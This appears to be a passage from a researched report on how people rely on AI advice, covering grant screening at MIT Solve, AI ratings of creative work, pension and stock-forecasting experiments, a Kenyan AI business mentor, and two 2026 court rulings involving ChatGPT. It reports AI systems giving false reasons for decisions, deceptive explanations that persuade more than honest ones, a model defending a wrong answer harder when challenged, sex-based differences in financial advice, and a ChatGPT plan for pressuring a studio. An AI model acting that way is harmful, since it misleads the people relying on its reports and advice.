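Other experiments have found that AI explanations persuade people without helping them much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied classification tasks, which do have right answers. Written rationales made people rely on the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy was not meaningfully better than with the prediction alone. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues,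 2025) found, in an experiment with 589 people on true and false information, that deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Explanations that aren't tied to the facts can include whatever sounds best, and there is a good deal of room for this in matters of taste.

In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues attribute the extra compliance to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the criteria. Consistency is a weak reason for confidence here because the same model wrote all the rationales for an application from the same document. If it got the venture wrong, the same error could run through five favourable paragraphs that may look like five separate points in the application's favour.

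A model's reasons can also be worse than its decisions. After the experiment, MIT Solve began using an AI tool that sorts applications into pass, fail and a middle group for staff to read. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that people who audited 80 of the tool's pass or fail decisions agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed, which is less harmful than the reverse. But in 53 percent of the cases where the tool and staff both rejected an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong. They judged 63 percent of its longer explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

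This tool gave false reasons for many sound rejections. A screener who judged the tool by its reasons would have doubted those rejections. A screener who believed the reasons would have rejected the right applications but formed false beliefs about them, which she might then repeat to the applicant or use in judging the next application.

Questioning an AI's recommendation can backfire. MIT Sloan reports a study in which BCG consultants challenged a language model's advice on a business case. The more they pushed, the more strongly the model argued for its first answer, even when that answer was wrong. This is the opposite of sycophancy, and it is hard to predict which one a user will get. If the producer objects that the third script is funnier, the chatbot may switch to the third or produce more arguments for the second, and she learns little about the scripts either way.

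### How well AI ratings match people's

AI ratings of single creative works have a mostly poor record, which makes persuasive reasons more of a problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of the same human-written stories, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both put the stories in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was highest for how elaborate a story was, at 0.31, and was only 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, if someone picked two stories at random, the AI and the human raters would agree on which was more elaborate about 66 percent of the time, and on which was more surprising about half the time. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) used a different measure and found a correlation of 0.159 between AI scores and those of human reviewers. It also found that AI tended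 to rate plots as unoriginal.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) is more encouraging. Three people rated 200 stories on criteria drawn from narrative theory, such as whether events followed logically and whether the story was complete. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median human rating, compared with 0.40 between a typical annotator and the median of the other two. The comparison slightly favours the model, because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two. The criteria also concern how a story is built, so a model that judges them decently may still be a poor judge of whether a script will surprise anyone.

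*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, helps reconcile these results. AI and human ratings agree well on how story-writing systems rank against each other, but only weakly or moderately on individual stories. Averaging over many stories probably cancels out many of the errors in individual ratings. The producer is choosing one of three scripts to fund, so she doesn't get that benefit.

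Human experts don't agree especially well either. On a creative writing test described in the survey, early models' scores had almost no correlation with experts' scores, but the experts' agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) found that scientists' own ratings of early research ideas changed over time. Such inconsistency limits how closely any judge, human or machine, can match human ratings, but it doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.01.

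Audience behaviour is a firmer test, and a general-purpose model did badly when asked to predict it for headlines. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked a model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines readers would click. It was right about half the time, about the same as chance. It favoured headlines phrased as questions, which people say they like but which reduce clicks. After training on records of real clicks, the same model was right 86.5 percent of the time. A trained model less than a tenth of its size beat every leading model that the researchers tested by prompting alone.

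A chatbot's opinion about what audiences want is probably closer to a summary of what people say about audiences than to a measurement of them. With the right data, though, audience response can be quite predictable. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025) used real production data to test whether language models could identify hits before viewers had responded. Given information about each film, the models significantly outperformed several baselines. The paper proposes using them to help score large volumes of new releases, which is much easier than picking one script to finance because a few wrong scores among thousands do little damage.

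### The human alternative

An AI's faults as a judge of creative work have to be weighed against those of the people it would replace or advise. In the MIT Solve data, for example, an applicant's chances depended partly on when the application came up. Evaluators passed about five percentage points fewer applications in the second half of their session than in the first, after adjusting for which applications they saw, and spent about 25 seconds less on each.

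*Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who had just reviewed 18 grant proposals, makes the case for AI by arguing that it can apply a rubric more consistently than human reviewers. Reviewers treat their scores as careful measurements, but they have biases and often work under great time pressure. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes the same time pressure at a funder whose generalist reviewers cut more than 70 proposals to about 15 each year.

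Consistency is useful, but a consistent model can still be inaccurate. A model that undervalues surprise will do so in every script, whereas a tired reader's mistakes are more or less random. Models aren't fully consistent either. Lane and colleagues warn that the same model can evaluate the same application differently on different runs.

The time savings are also smaller than they first appear if a person still makes every decision. In the experiment, AI advice didn't make evaluators faster. A funder saves time when the AI decides some cases alone, which may be reasonable for clearly weak applications. People rejected between 59 and 73 percent of the applications that MIT Solve's tool had left for them, depending on the category, and only 3 percent of that group reached the semi-finals. The organisation is considering letting the tool reject more on its own, and it can decide this sensibly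 because it audited the tool and tracked what happened to the applications.

### When everyone asks the same model

An AI could improve each producer's choices and still make the industry's choices worse overall. Suppose a good script goes to five producers, each of whom wrongly rejects 30 percent of good scripts. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 1 in 400. Now suppose all five ask the same model and follow its answer, and the model also wrongly rejects 30 percent of good scripts. Each producer is as accurate as before, but the chance that all five reject the script rises to 30 percent.

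Even without AI, real producers don't choose independently, because they read the same trade press and chase the same recent hits. People also don't always follow an AI, and their choices converge on its taste only once most of them do. In the MIT Solve experiment, shared advice made evaluators agree more when it matched what most of them already thought, but it seems to have made them agree less on the subjective rejections. If the applications in that group are treated as alike, two evaluators picked at random would have agreed about 64 percent of the time without advice and about 51 percent with it, because some followed the AI and others kept to the usual view.

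The best-known evidence that AI makes creative work more alike is about making work rather than choosing it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found that short stories written with AI ideas were rated more creative but resembled one another more. In *The Crowdless Future?* (2024), Boussioux and colleagues compared people's business ideas with ideas that people and AI produced together. The human ideas were more novel, but the joint ideas scored higher on value. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

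In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a larger experiment at Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals worked on real product problems with or without AI, alone or in pairs. AI improved the quality of the ideas, and that quality varied about as much as it did without AI. This doesn't show that the ideas varied in content, since similar ideas can range from poor to excellent. The gains came mainly from generating better ideas. AI did little to improve people's accuracy in choosing among them, which is the task the producer faces.

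Models from different companies make similar choices between films. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between pairs from a list of 200 films. All eight more often chose films that critics admired but few people saw over commercial hits that critics ignored. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the acclaimed film in 66 percent of these pairs, GPT-5.4 did so in 88 percent, and the other models fell in between. *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* were among the highest ranked, and *Cars 2* was near the bottom.

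If this shared taste carries over to new work, a producer who asks a second chatbot for an independent opinion may get much the same one, and five producers who each use a different chatbot may do little better than if they all used the same one. But the models were probably trained on a lot of writing about these films, so their rankings may reflect reputations learned from the same reviews. An unproduced script has no reviews, so models might disagree about it much more.

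Convergence can also happen when no reviewer consults an AI. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* explains that researchers at Northwestern University obtained the federal funding proposals, funded and unfunded, that two large American universities submitted from 2021 to 2025. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive and closer to what the agencies had recently funded. At the National Institutes of Health, they were also more likely to win, and as far as the researchers know, the reviewers who favoured them were human. The study can't show that the AI writing caused the success, and clearer prose may account for some of it.

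## Investing and forecasting on an AI's advice

A saver who asks an AI how to divide her pension among several funds can check later what each one earned, but she also has to decide how much risk to take, and she can't work that out from share prices. Researchers who study pension choices can measure how much the advice changes people's choices, but they can't simply count how often people accept a wrong answer, because a cautious portfolio and a bold one can both be sensible.

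### Two recommendations for one pension

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their workplace pensions and bear the risk. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility (how widely returns vary). They then saw an AI's portfolio beside their own and could change their allocation. They received a bonus of up to 30,000 won, roughly 20 dollars, based on a simulation of how their final portfolio would grow until they turned 60, so both return and risk affected it.

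The researchers had given the same table to two OpenAI models, which produced different portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo put 60 percent of the balance into high-risk products, while GPT-4o put 20 percent into them. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios, chosen at random, and knew that it came from an AI but not which model. Half the participants also saw a short rationale.

If everyone had copied the portfolio they saw, the two groups would have ended up 40 percentage points apart in their high-risk holdings. If everyone had ignored it, there would have been no gap beyond chance, because random assignment had made the groups alike. They ended up 13.7 points apart, so about 34 percent of the difference between the recommendations reached people's portfolios. Choi and colleagues call this share pass-through:

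pass-through = difference between the two groups' final portfolios ÷ difference between the two recommendations

A single measure covers all eleven products. It places each participant on a line from the conservative recommendation, at 0, to the aggressive one, at 1, at the point closest to her portfolio. After adjustment for starting positions, the group that saw the aggressive recommendation finished 0.37 further along the line than the other group. Overall pass-through was therefore about 37 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points.

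| Aggressive minus conservative | Recommendations | Final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | +6.3 points | +2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | +40 points | +13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | +0.01 | None detectable |

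The Sharpe ratio measures an investor's return relative to the risk she takes. It is the return a portfolio earns above a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility. The recommendation people saw changed how much risk they took but made no detectable difference to this ratio. The calculation assumes that the products rise and fall independently. Assuming a modest correlation instead reverses the two recommendations' ranking by Sharpe ratio, so the experiment doesn't reliably show which model gave the more efficient advice.

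The results for individuals were similar. After seeing the AI's portfolio, 81 percent of participants changed their own. Of those, 95 percent moved toward the recommendation, and the average change covered about half the distance to it. Including people who changed nothing, the average weight on advice was 0.41, a little above the 0.30 to 0.35 that is typical when people get advice on a single number. People also responded to the particular portfolio they saw. After Choi and colleagues controlled for that portfolio, the changes had no relation to the one the other group saw.

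The participants kept much of their original plans, and many made changes the AI hadn't suggested, so they weren't treating it as an oracle. Yet the two groups began with the same average appetite for risk and ended up taking different amounts of it because of a random assignment. If one saver earned 4 percent a year and another earned 5.2 percent, the second would have about a quarter more after 20 years, but she would also have faced a greater chance of a bad result. Outside the experiment, the chatbot a person happens to have on her phone takes the place of the random assignment.

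The same model can also give different answers to the same question. The researchers asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common portfolio. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio 32 times and GPT-4o gave its own only 16 times, so a saver who asked GPT-4o once would most likely have got a different one.

Rationales made no detectable difference to pass-through, which was 41 percent with a rationale and 32 percent without. The gap could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The rationales were also single paragraphs about balancing growth and stability, while the ones that swayed MIT Solve's evaluators ran to about 200 words on each application.

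Sticking to one's own plan wasn't always good judgment either, and overriding a good adviser can cost money. When the researchers asked afterwards, 27 percent of participants thought their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 percent of all participants. Those who wrongly believed it had moved about 14 percent of the way toward the AI's recommendation, compared with 26 percent for the others. Some of them may have formed the belief later, to justify a choice they had already made.

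The experiment used models from the spring of 2024, and newer ones might recommend different portfolios. It also made everyone choose before seeing the advice, so it may understate how closely people follow a chatbot when they ask it first.

### Executives forecast Nvidia

Forecasts, unlike pension portfolios, can eventually be checked for accuracy. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict chipmaker Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT while others talked to their peers, and everyone could revise their prediction afterward.

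The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts improved. The researchers suggest that the results differed because ChatGPT relied on past trends, seemed authoritative, and lacked the caution that people feel about losing money. Executives in a group may also restrain one another, since nobody wants to give the most extreme forecast.

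The finding on accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests. They all forecast the same share, so whether optimism was a mistake depended mostly on Nvidia's price in the following month. If the price had jumped, the ChatGPT users might have looked like the better forecasters. The changes in optimism and confidence are more informative because they don't depend on a single price. But they don't show how the same executives would have done with a duller share, or over a year.

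### Trend-following and optimism in AI forecasts

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion about past trends directly, mostly with GPT-4o. They took 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people competed to predict how ten shares would rank by performance over the next week. They gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weeks of returns for each set of ten, without company names, and asked it to make the same prediction.

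GPT-4o gave high rankings to shares that had recently risen. The latest week's return influenced its rankings more than ten times as much as the previous week's, compared with about three times as much for the human contestants. But shares that had just risen tended to fall back slightly the following week, so the shares GPT-4o ranked highly tended to do worse than those it ranked low. The humans made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

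This habit depended little on the data. The researchers generated artificial market returns, some that tended to continue in the same direction and others that tended to reverse. GPT-4o's outlook followed the latest month almost as strongly when returns tended to reverse as when they tended to continue. The results were much the same when the researchers kept the numbers but described them as changes in companies' cash flow.

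In a separate test, the team gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for a single share and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Across 485 cases, the average forecast was 2.0 percent. The shares had earned an average of 1.38 percent a month in the data GPT-4o saw, and they earned 1.12 percent in the month it was forecasting. Compounded over a year, the forecast comes to about 27 percent and the actual return to about 14 percent. The gap could be chance in a sample this small, but it was clear in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts. GPT-4o hardly ever predicted a loss.

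Its long-run forecasts were even stranger. Asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave answers that averaged 4.11 percent. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to more than $100,000 over the decade. Four percent a month doesn't look absurd at a glance, but an investor who did this calculation would probably dismiss the forecast.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the next month's return 80 percent of the time. Its ranges contained the return 69 percent of the time, and most of the misses were returns above the top of the range. Ranges copied from the past data would have contained it 78 percent of the time. GPT-4o thus overestimated the average return but underestimated how large the gains could be. Company finance chiefs did much worse on a similar task in an earlier survey. Their 80 percent ranges for the whole stock market contained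 the actual return only 36 percent of the time.

Telling the models to consider and avoid human biases had little effect. The most successful prompt summarised research on how investors wrongly expect trends to continue, and reduced the influence of the latest month by about a third. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk by Green, adds that the models demonstrate knowledge of the concepts involved. A chatbot could therefore give an investor a sound explanation of trend-following and then a forecast biased by it.

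A second chatbot would probably not have corrected the first. GPT-4o's answers about the outlook for the whole market had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. These models are now old, but later work has found the problem too. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) asked a model for monthly forecasts of large American companies' shares. If one share had risen 10 points more than another in the latest month, the model's forecast for that share the next month was about 4 points higher, other things being equal. The paper tries to remove the bias through further training instead of better prompts.

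A model that forecasts poorly from past prices can still be useful to investors. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT models had some success predicting daily returns from news headlines, and others in which the models summarised company reports well. Both tasks involve reading text, which is closer to what language models are built for than forecasting from past prices. But an investor who has seen a chatbot explain an annual report clearly could easily take that as evidence that it can also predict the share price.

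### When the adviser shares the investor's bias

Advice usually helps because two people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when they combine their views. It helps less when both err in the same direction. Suppose a share will return 1.1 percent next month. An investor expects 1.8 percent because the share has been rising, a chatbot predicts 2.0 percent for the same reason, and a sceptical colleague predicts 0.6 percent. The investor moves her forecast 40 percent of the way toward any advice she gets. The chatbot's prediction would therefore raise her forecast to 1.88 percent, while her colleague's would lower it to 1.32 percent, closer to the actual return.

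The chatbot's advice moves her estimate to 1.88 percent, further from the truth, while the colleague's moves it to 1.32, much closer. The chatbot's own error is 0.9 points and the colleague's is 0.5, but that difference doesn't fully explain the result. If the colleague had said 0.2, his error would have been as large as the chatbot's, yet she would have ended up at 1.16, even closer to the truth. This may be part of what happened with Nvidia, although the experiment can't confirm it.

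The chatbot also makes her more confident, because its forecast is close to her own and seems to support it. An AI that repeats a user's stated opinion has a similar effect, but she could detect this by hiding her opinion or stating the opposite one. That test would not work here, because the chatbot would forecast 2.0 percent whatever she said. Its bias probably comes from the market commentary in its training data, and she has been reading the same sort of commentary for years.

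Asking an AI for its reasons might help a well-informed investor. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts, it mostly pointed to recent gains and "upward momentum". In this case, the explanation fits how the forecasts behaved. An investor who knows that a few good months predict very little could discount the forecasts, but the explanation sounds like evidence to someone who doesn't know that.

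Investors who only partly follow AI advice are still affected by its errors. If people's expectations respond to AI advice about as much as the Korean portfolios did, a forecast that is 0.9 points too high will raise those expectations by about 0.3 points. That is a small amount for one investor, but similar models would push many investors in the same direction, whereas their individual mistakes would tend to cancel out. Green also warns that the biases could reach household portfolios if companies put a chatbot in front of a robo-adviser, the software that builds and manages a portfolio automatically.

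### How many people ask AI about money

A Gallup poll with the financial firm Edward Jones asked American adults about the financial guidance they had sought in the past year. It surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, according to the Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). Sentinel Colorado reports that about one in five of those who had sought financial advice turned to AI. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) gives this as about 20 percent of Americans, but Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* notes that only about three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance. The share of all adults who turned to AI is therefore closer to 15 percent.

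Other surveys give much higher figures. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of American and British adults said they used AI for financial guidance. *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* (2026), by the market-research firm STRAT7, puts the British figure at 55 percent. Some of the gap probably comes from how the survey questions were worded. Someone who once asked a chatbot what an index fund is has used AI for a financial question, but may not think of that as seeking advice.

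None of these figures shows how many people act on an AI's answer without checking it. Credit One Bank's *51% of US Consumers Expect AI to Replace Financial Advisors* comes closest. In it, 20 percent of consumers said they had made a significant financial decision primarily on an AI tool's recommendation, though "primarily" could include people who checked the recommendation carefully first. In a 2024 Motley Fool survey cited by Chen and colleagues, 35 percent of people who used generative AI said they used it to make the final decision on buying or selling a share. Both surveys come from companies with products to promote.

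People who use AI for money advice don't necessarily trust it much. In the Gallup poll, about three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's advice, and 3 percent had a great deal. Nearly eight in ten had at least some confidence in human financial advisers, but only about a third of those who sought advice went to one. Advisers charge fees and chatbots are often free, so use is a poor measure of trust here, much as it was in Skitka's flight simulator. A quarter of people under 46 had used AI for financial guidance, compared with 7 percent of baby boomers.

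### The same adviser, different advice

Choukhmane and colleagues studied what would happen to people who followed this advice throughout their working lives. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write the questions they would ask an AI about spending and investing. They then simulated many lifetimes of earning, saving and occasional unemployment. At each age, a simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a question written by a similar survey respondent, updated with the simulated person's own finances, and followed its advice.

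Most of the advice was sensible. It led nearly all the simulated people to invest in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and to hold a smaller share of their savings there after 45. Nearly all of them had more than 10,000 dollars saved by 30, while many of the real people had very little. For someone with no savings and no plan, following such advice without much thought would probably be an improvement.

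GPT-5.2's advice was faulty in its details. It tended to use round numbers and fixed rules, and it advised people to spend too little in retirement. It also told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. The researchers reduced some of these problems by writing a question that gave full financial details and explicitly asked for lifetime planning, but ordinary users are unlikely to write one like it.

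The advice also varied with who was asking. Simulated people had about 5 percent more wealth at 60 when their questions came from men, people who knew more about finance, or people who had used AI for money advice before. Women and people who knew less about finance got advice to put less of their savings into shares, and people new to AI got advice to save less.

To find out why men and women got different answers, the researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's sex and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds remained when the labels were the same, so that part came from differences in what men and women had written. The other third came from the model, which recommended more shares when the same question was labelled as a man's. Labels for race made essentially no difference. The results were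 similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

A good adviser should provide some of this variation, because people who describe different worries may need different portfolios. The one-third that comes from the label is harder to defend. A woman who gets a cautious recommendation can't know that a man with the same question would have got a bolder one, unless she asks again as a man. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice exactly, every year. If they follow it only partly, as the Korean savers did, the differences in wealth should be smaller.

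### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

Small business owners make another kind of financial bet when they change a price, stock a new product or pay for an advert. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 owners in Kenya in 2023. Half got an AI mentor, built on GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other half got links to business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers then asked the owners about their revenue and profits over several months.

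On average, the mentor had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse with the mentor than without it, while those above the median may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After a correction for testing several outcomes, the gain falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

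On average, the owners of the weaker businesses would have done better financially without the advice, so they relied on it too much. They did so even though the researchers had told everyone that the mentor could be wrong and that they should think carefully about which suggestions to use. Everyone who got the mentor also got this warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped.

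Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers. Otis and colleagues conclude that the difference came from which suggestions the owners carried out. The mentor usually offered three to five strategies at a time, so owners usually had to choose. David Holtz, one of the researchers, explains in Columbia Business School's *AI Widening Gap Between High and Low Performers* that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked ones that suited their circumstances. In the terms used for the budget proposals, the weaker owners had a problem with discrimination, and following the mentor less often might not have fixed it.

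The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The researchers searched the owners' descriptions of the changes they had made for any mention of discounts or advertising:

| Owners who mentioned discounts or advertising | Without the mentor | With the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker businesses | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger businesses | 55% | 50% |

The mentor raised the figure for weaker businesses by 12 points, which fits Holtz's account. But that brought it only to about the level of the stronger businesses that had no mentor, so discounts and adverts can't be bad for everyone. They may suit some businesses much better than others. A shop that buys an item for 60 shillings and sells it for 100 can make up for a 5 percent price cut by selling about 14 percent more. A shop that pays 90 for the item would have to sell twice as many. If weaker businesses tend to have thinner margins, the same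 reasonable suggestion could help one owner and hurt another, even if everything in it is true.

Two conversations in the study's appendix show what choosing well might involve. When the mentor suggested unusual dishes to the owner of a fast-food stall, one of the stronger businesses, the owner objected that they would cost more to make and that the customers had little money. The mentor then proposed cheaper versions. A milk seller with one of the weaker businesses asked what else to sell, took up a suggestion to try other dairy products, and later reported that yoghurt hadn't worked. The stall owner used knowledge of the customers to judge the idea before spending anything, whereas the milk seller found out by buying stock. Two examples can't establish a pattern, and trying a product is sometimes the only way to learn whether it will sell.

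The explanation has also changed since a February 2024 draft, in which Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The researchers had registered seven factors in advance as possible explanations, such as management practices and use of time, and the mentor had no clear effect on any of them. The loss was measured in a randomised comparison, so it is much better established than the reason for it.

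The Kenyan owners decided for themselves whether to advertise, so we can learn little from their results about companies that let software set their advertising budgets. Unlike the film producer, those companies can check the outcome. Suppose the software reports that its adverts produced 20 sales for every 1,000 people who saw them. The company could withhold the adverts from a random group of customers. If 50 in every 1,000 buy with the adverts and 45 in every 1,000 buy without them, the adverts produced only five of the 20 sales it reported, and the other 15 would have happened anyway.

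## Two court cases about decisions made with ChatGPT

In each of two American rulings from the first half of 2026, a judge found that people had acted unlawfully after consulting ChatGPT. Both rulings contain plenty of private messages and sworn testimony about what those people wanted before they asked the AI, which experiments mostly lack. But the cases can't measure the AI's influence as an experiment can, because nobody can rerun the decisions without the chatbot.

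### The Subnautica payment

In 2021 the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised a further payment, or "earnout", of up to $250 million, depending on the studio's revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including when to release games, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. The dispute that followed reached Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the judge, Will (2026), described the events in detail in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*.

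Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full payment. By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* in August, and Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million. Krafton's analysis valued the studio itself at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, the chief executive who had led the purchase, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

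Kim considered dismissing the three men. On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing them for cause probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and could bring a lawsuit and damage the company's reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He passed this on to Park, complained about the contract, and asked her to contact the legal department. Moments later, she sent him the clause that gave the founders and Gill control of the studio.

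Kim set up a task force at ChatGPT's suggestion, called Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, and it produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". The strategy advised Krafton to present the dispute as being about quality and fans' trust, lock down the publishing rights and access to the game's code, prepare its legal defence, and offer key staff incentives to stay.

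Over the next month, Krafton followed most of this advice. It falsely claimed on the studio's website that the founders were considering an invitation to lead work on the sequel again. It also took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online shop where the studio planned to release the game, and sent the founders a letter of legal demands. Settlement talks stalled, and on June 27 Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier. "Set a date," Kim replied. On July 1 Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

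During the lawsuit, Krafton dropped that reason and offered two others. It said the founders had secretly given up most of their work and all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. In March 2026, after a three-day trial, Vice Chancellor Will found that both reasons were pretexts. Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the men had made them to protect the studio's work, and they later returned the files. Will reinstated Gill with control over the game's release, extended the earnout period by 258 days, and left damages for a second phase of the case.

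### A second question to ChatGPT

The first ChatGPT answer recorded in the ruling was sound. It matched Park's warning, and nothing in the ruling suggests that the earnout was easy to cancel. Kim didn't over-rely on the answer either. He believed it enough to complain about it, but he kept looking for a way to cancel the earnout. Someone who treated ChatGPT as an oracle would have prepared to pay, or at least stopped looking.

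The later plan is harder to classify. Taking control of the Steam account contributed to Krafton's breach of contract, so it was poor advice for a company that wanted to stay out of court. But by then Kim had moved from asking whether Krafton could escape the payment to asking how it should respond if the studio wouldn't make a deal. ChatGPT could answer the second question with a plan for applying pressure without changing its answer to the first. It also advised Krafton to prepare memorandums on the contract and seek outside advice. A human adviser who had just called the earnout hard to cancel might have repeated the warning before helping with the next request. It is unclear whether ChatGPT did so.

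It is also unclear how Kim worded his questions. He admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. According to a translation of his message to Park, "now" ChatGPT "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. This may mean that it had given him more encouraging answers before the warning in the ruling, but one translated message is weak evidence for that.

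Press coverage has given ChatGPT a larger role than the ruling does. A photo caption in the Fortune article *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026) says that ChatGPT told Krafton to oust Gill. According to the ruling, Kim was considering dismissals before he asked ChatGPT, and the summary of the plan that Will quotes doesn't recommend dismissing anyone. The article also says that Kim bypassed his legal team, but Will found that he had brought in the legal department by the end of May.

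Gioino also reports that Will said executives are expected to exercise independent human judgment instead of handing good-faith decisions to an AI, but the ruling contains no such remark. The principle would be sensible, but it doesn't describe Kim's mistake very well. He had decided that the earnout was a bad deal before he opened ChatGPT, and he held to that view against both a colleague and the chatbot.

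ChatGPT still had some influence. Will credits it with the idea of the task force and most of the steps in the campaign against the studio. Kim may have trusted the plan too much, assuming it was workable because it was detailed. But the ruling doesn't establish how likely he thought it was to succeed, and he may have considered it a gamble worth taking with nearly $200 million at stake.

### One question for every grant

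The second case began in April 2025, when the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) found that Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had decided which grants to cancel. They were young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. Neither had any experience of awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

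Presidential orders had told agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. The agency's own staff first rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI for it, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications.

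ChatGPT answered yes for all of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced local officials, followed by the tag "#DEI" |
| Recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses | The texts give insight into Jewish thought |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It preserves underrepresented voices |
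| Digitising old books with movable flaps | It promotes inclusivity in digitisation |

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet, with the explanations in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings to make the final lists. The lists went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales but objected to some of them. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that funding should continue wherever the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, but he added that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and Fox sent out most of the cancellations the next day under McDonald's name.

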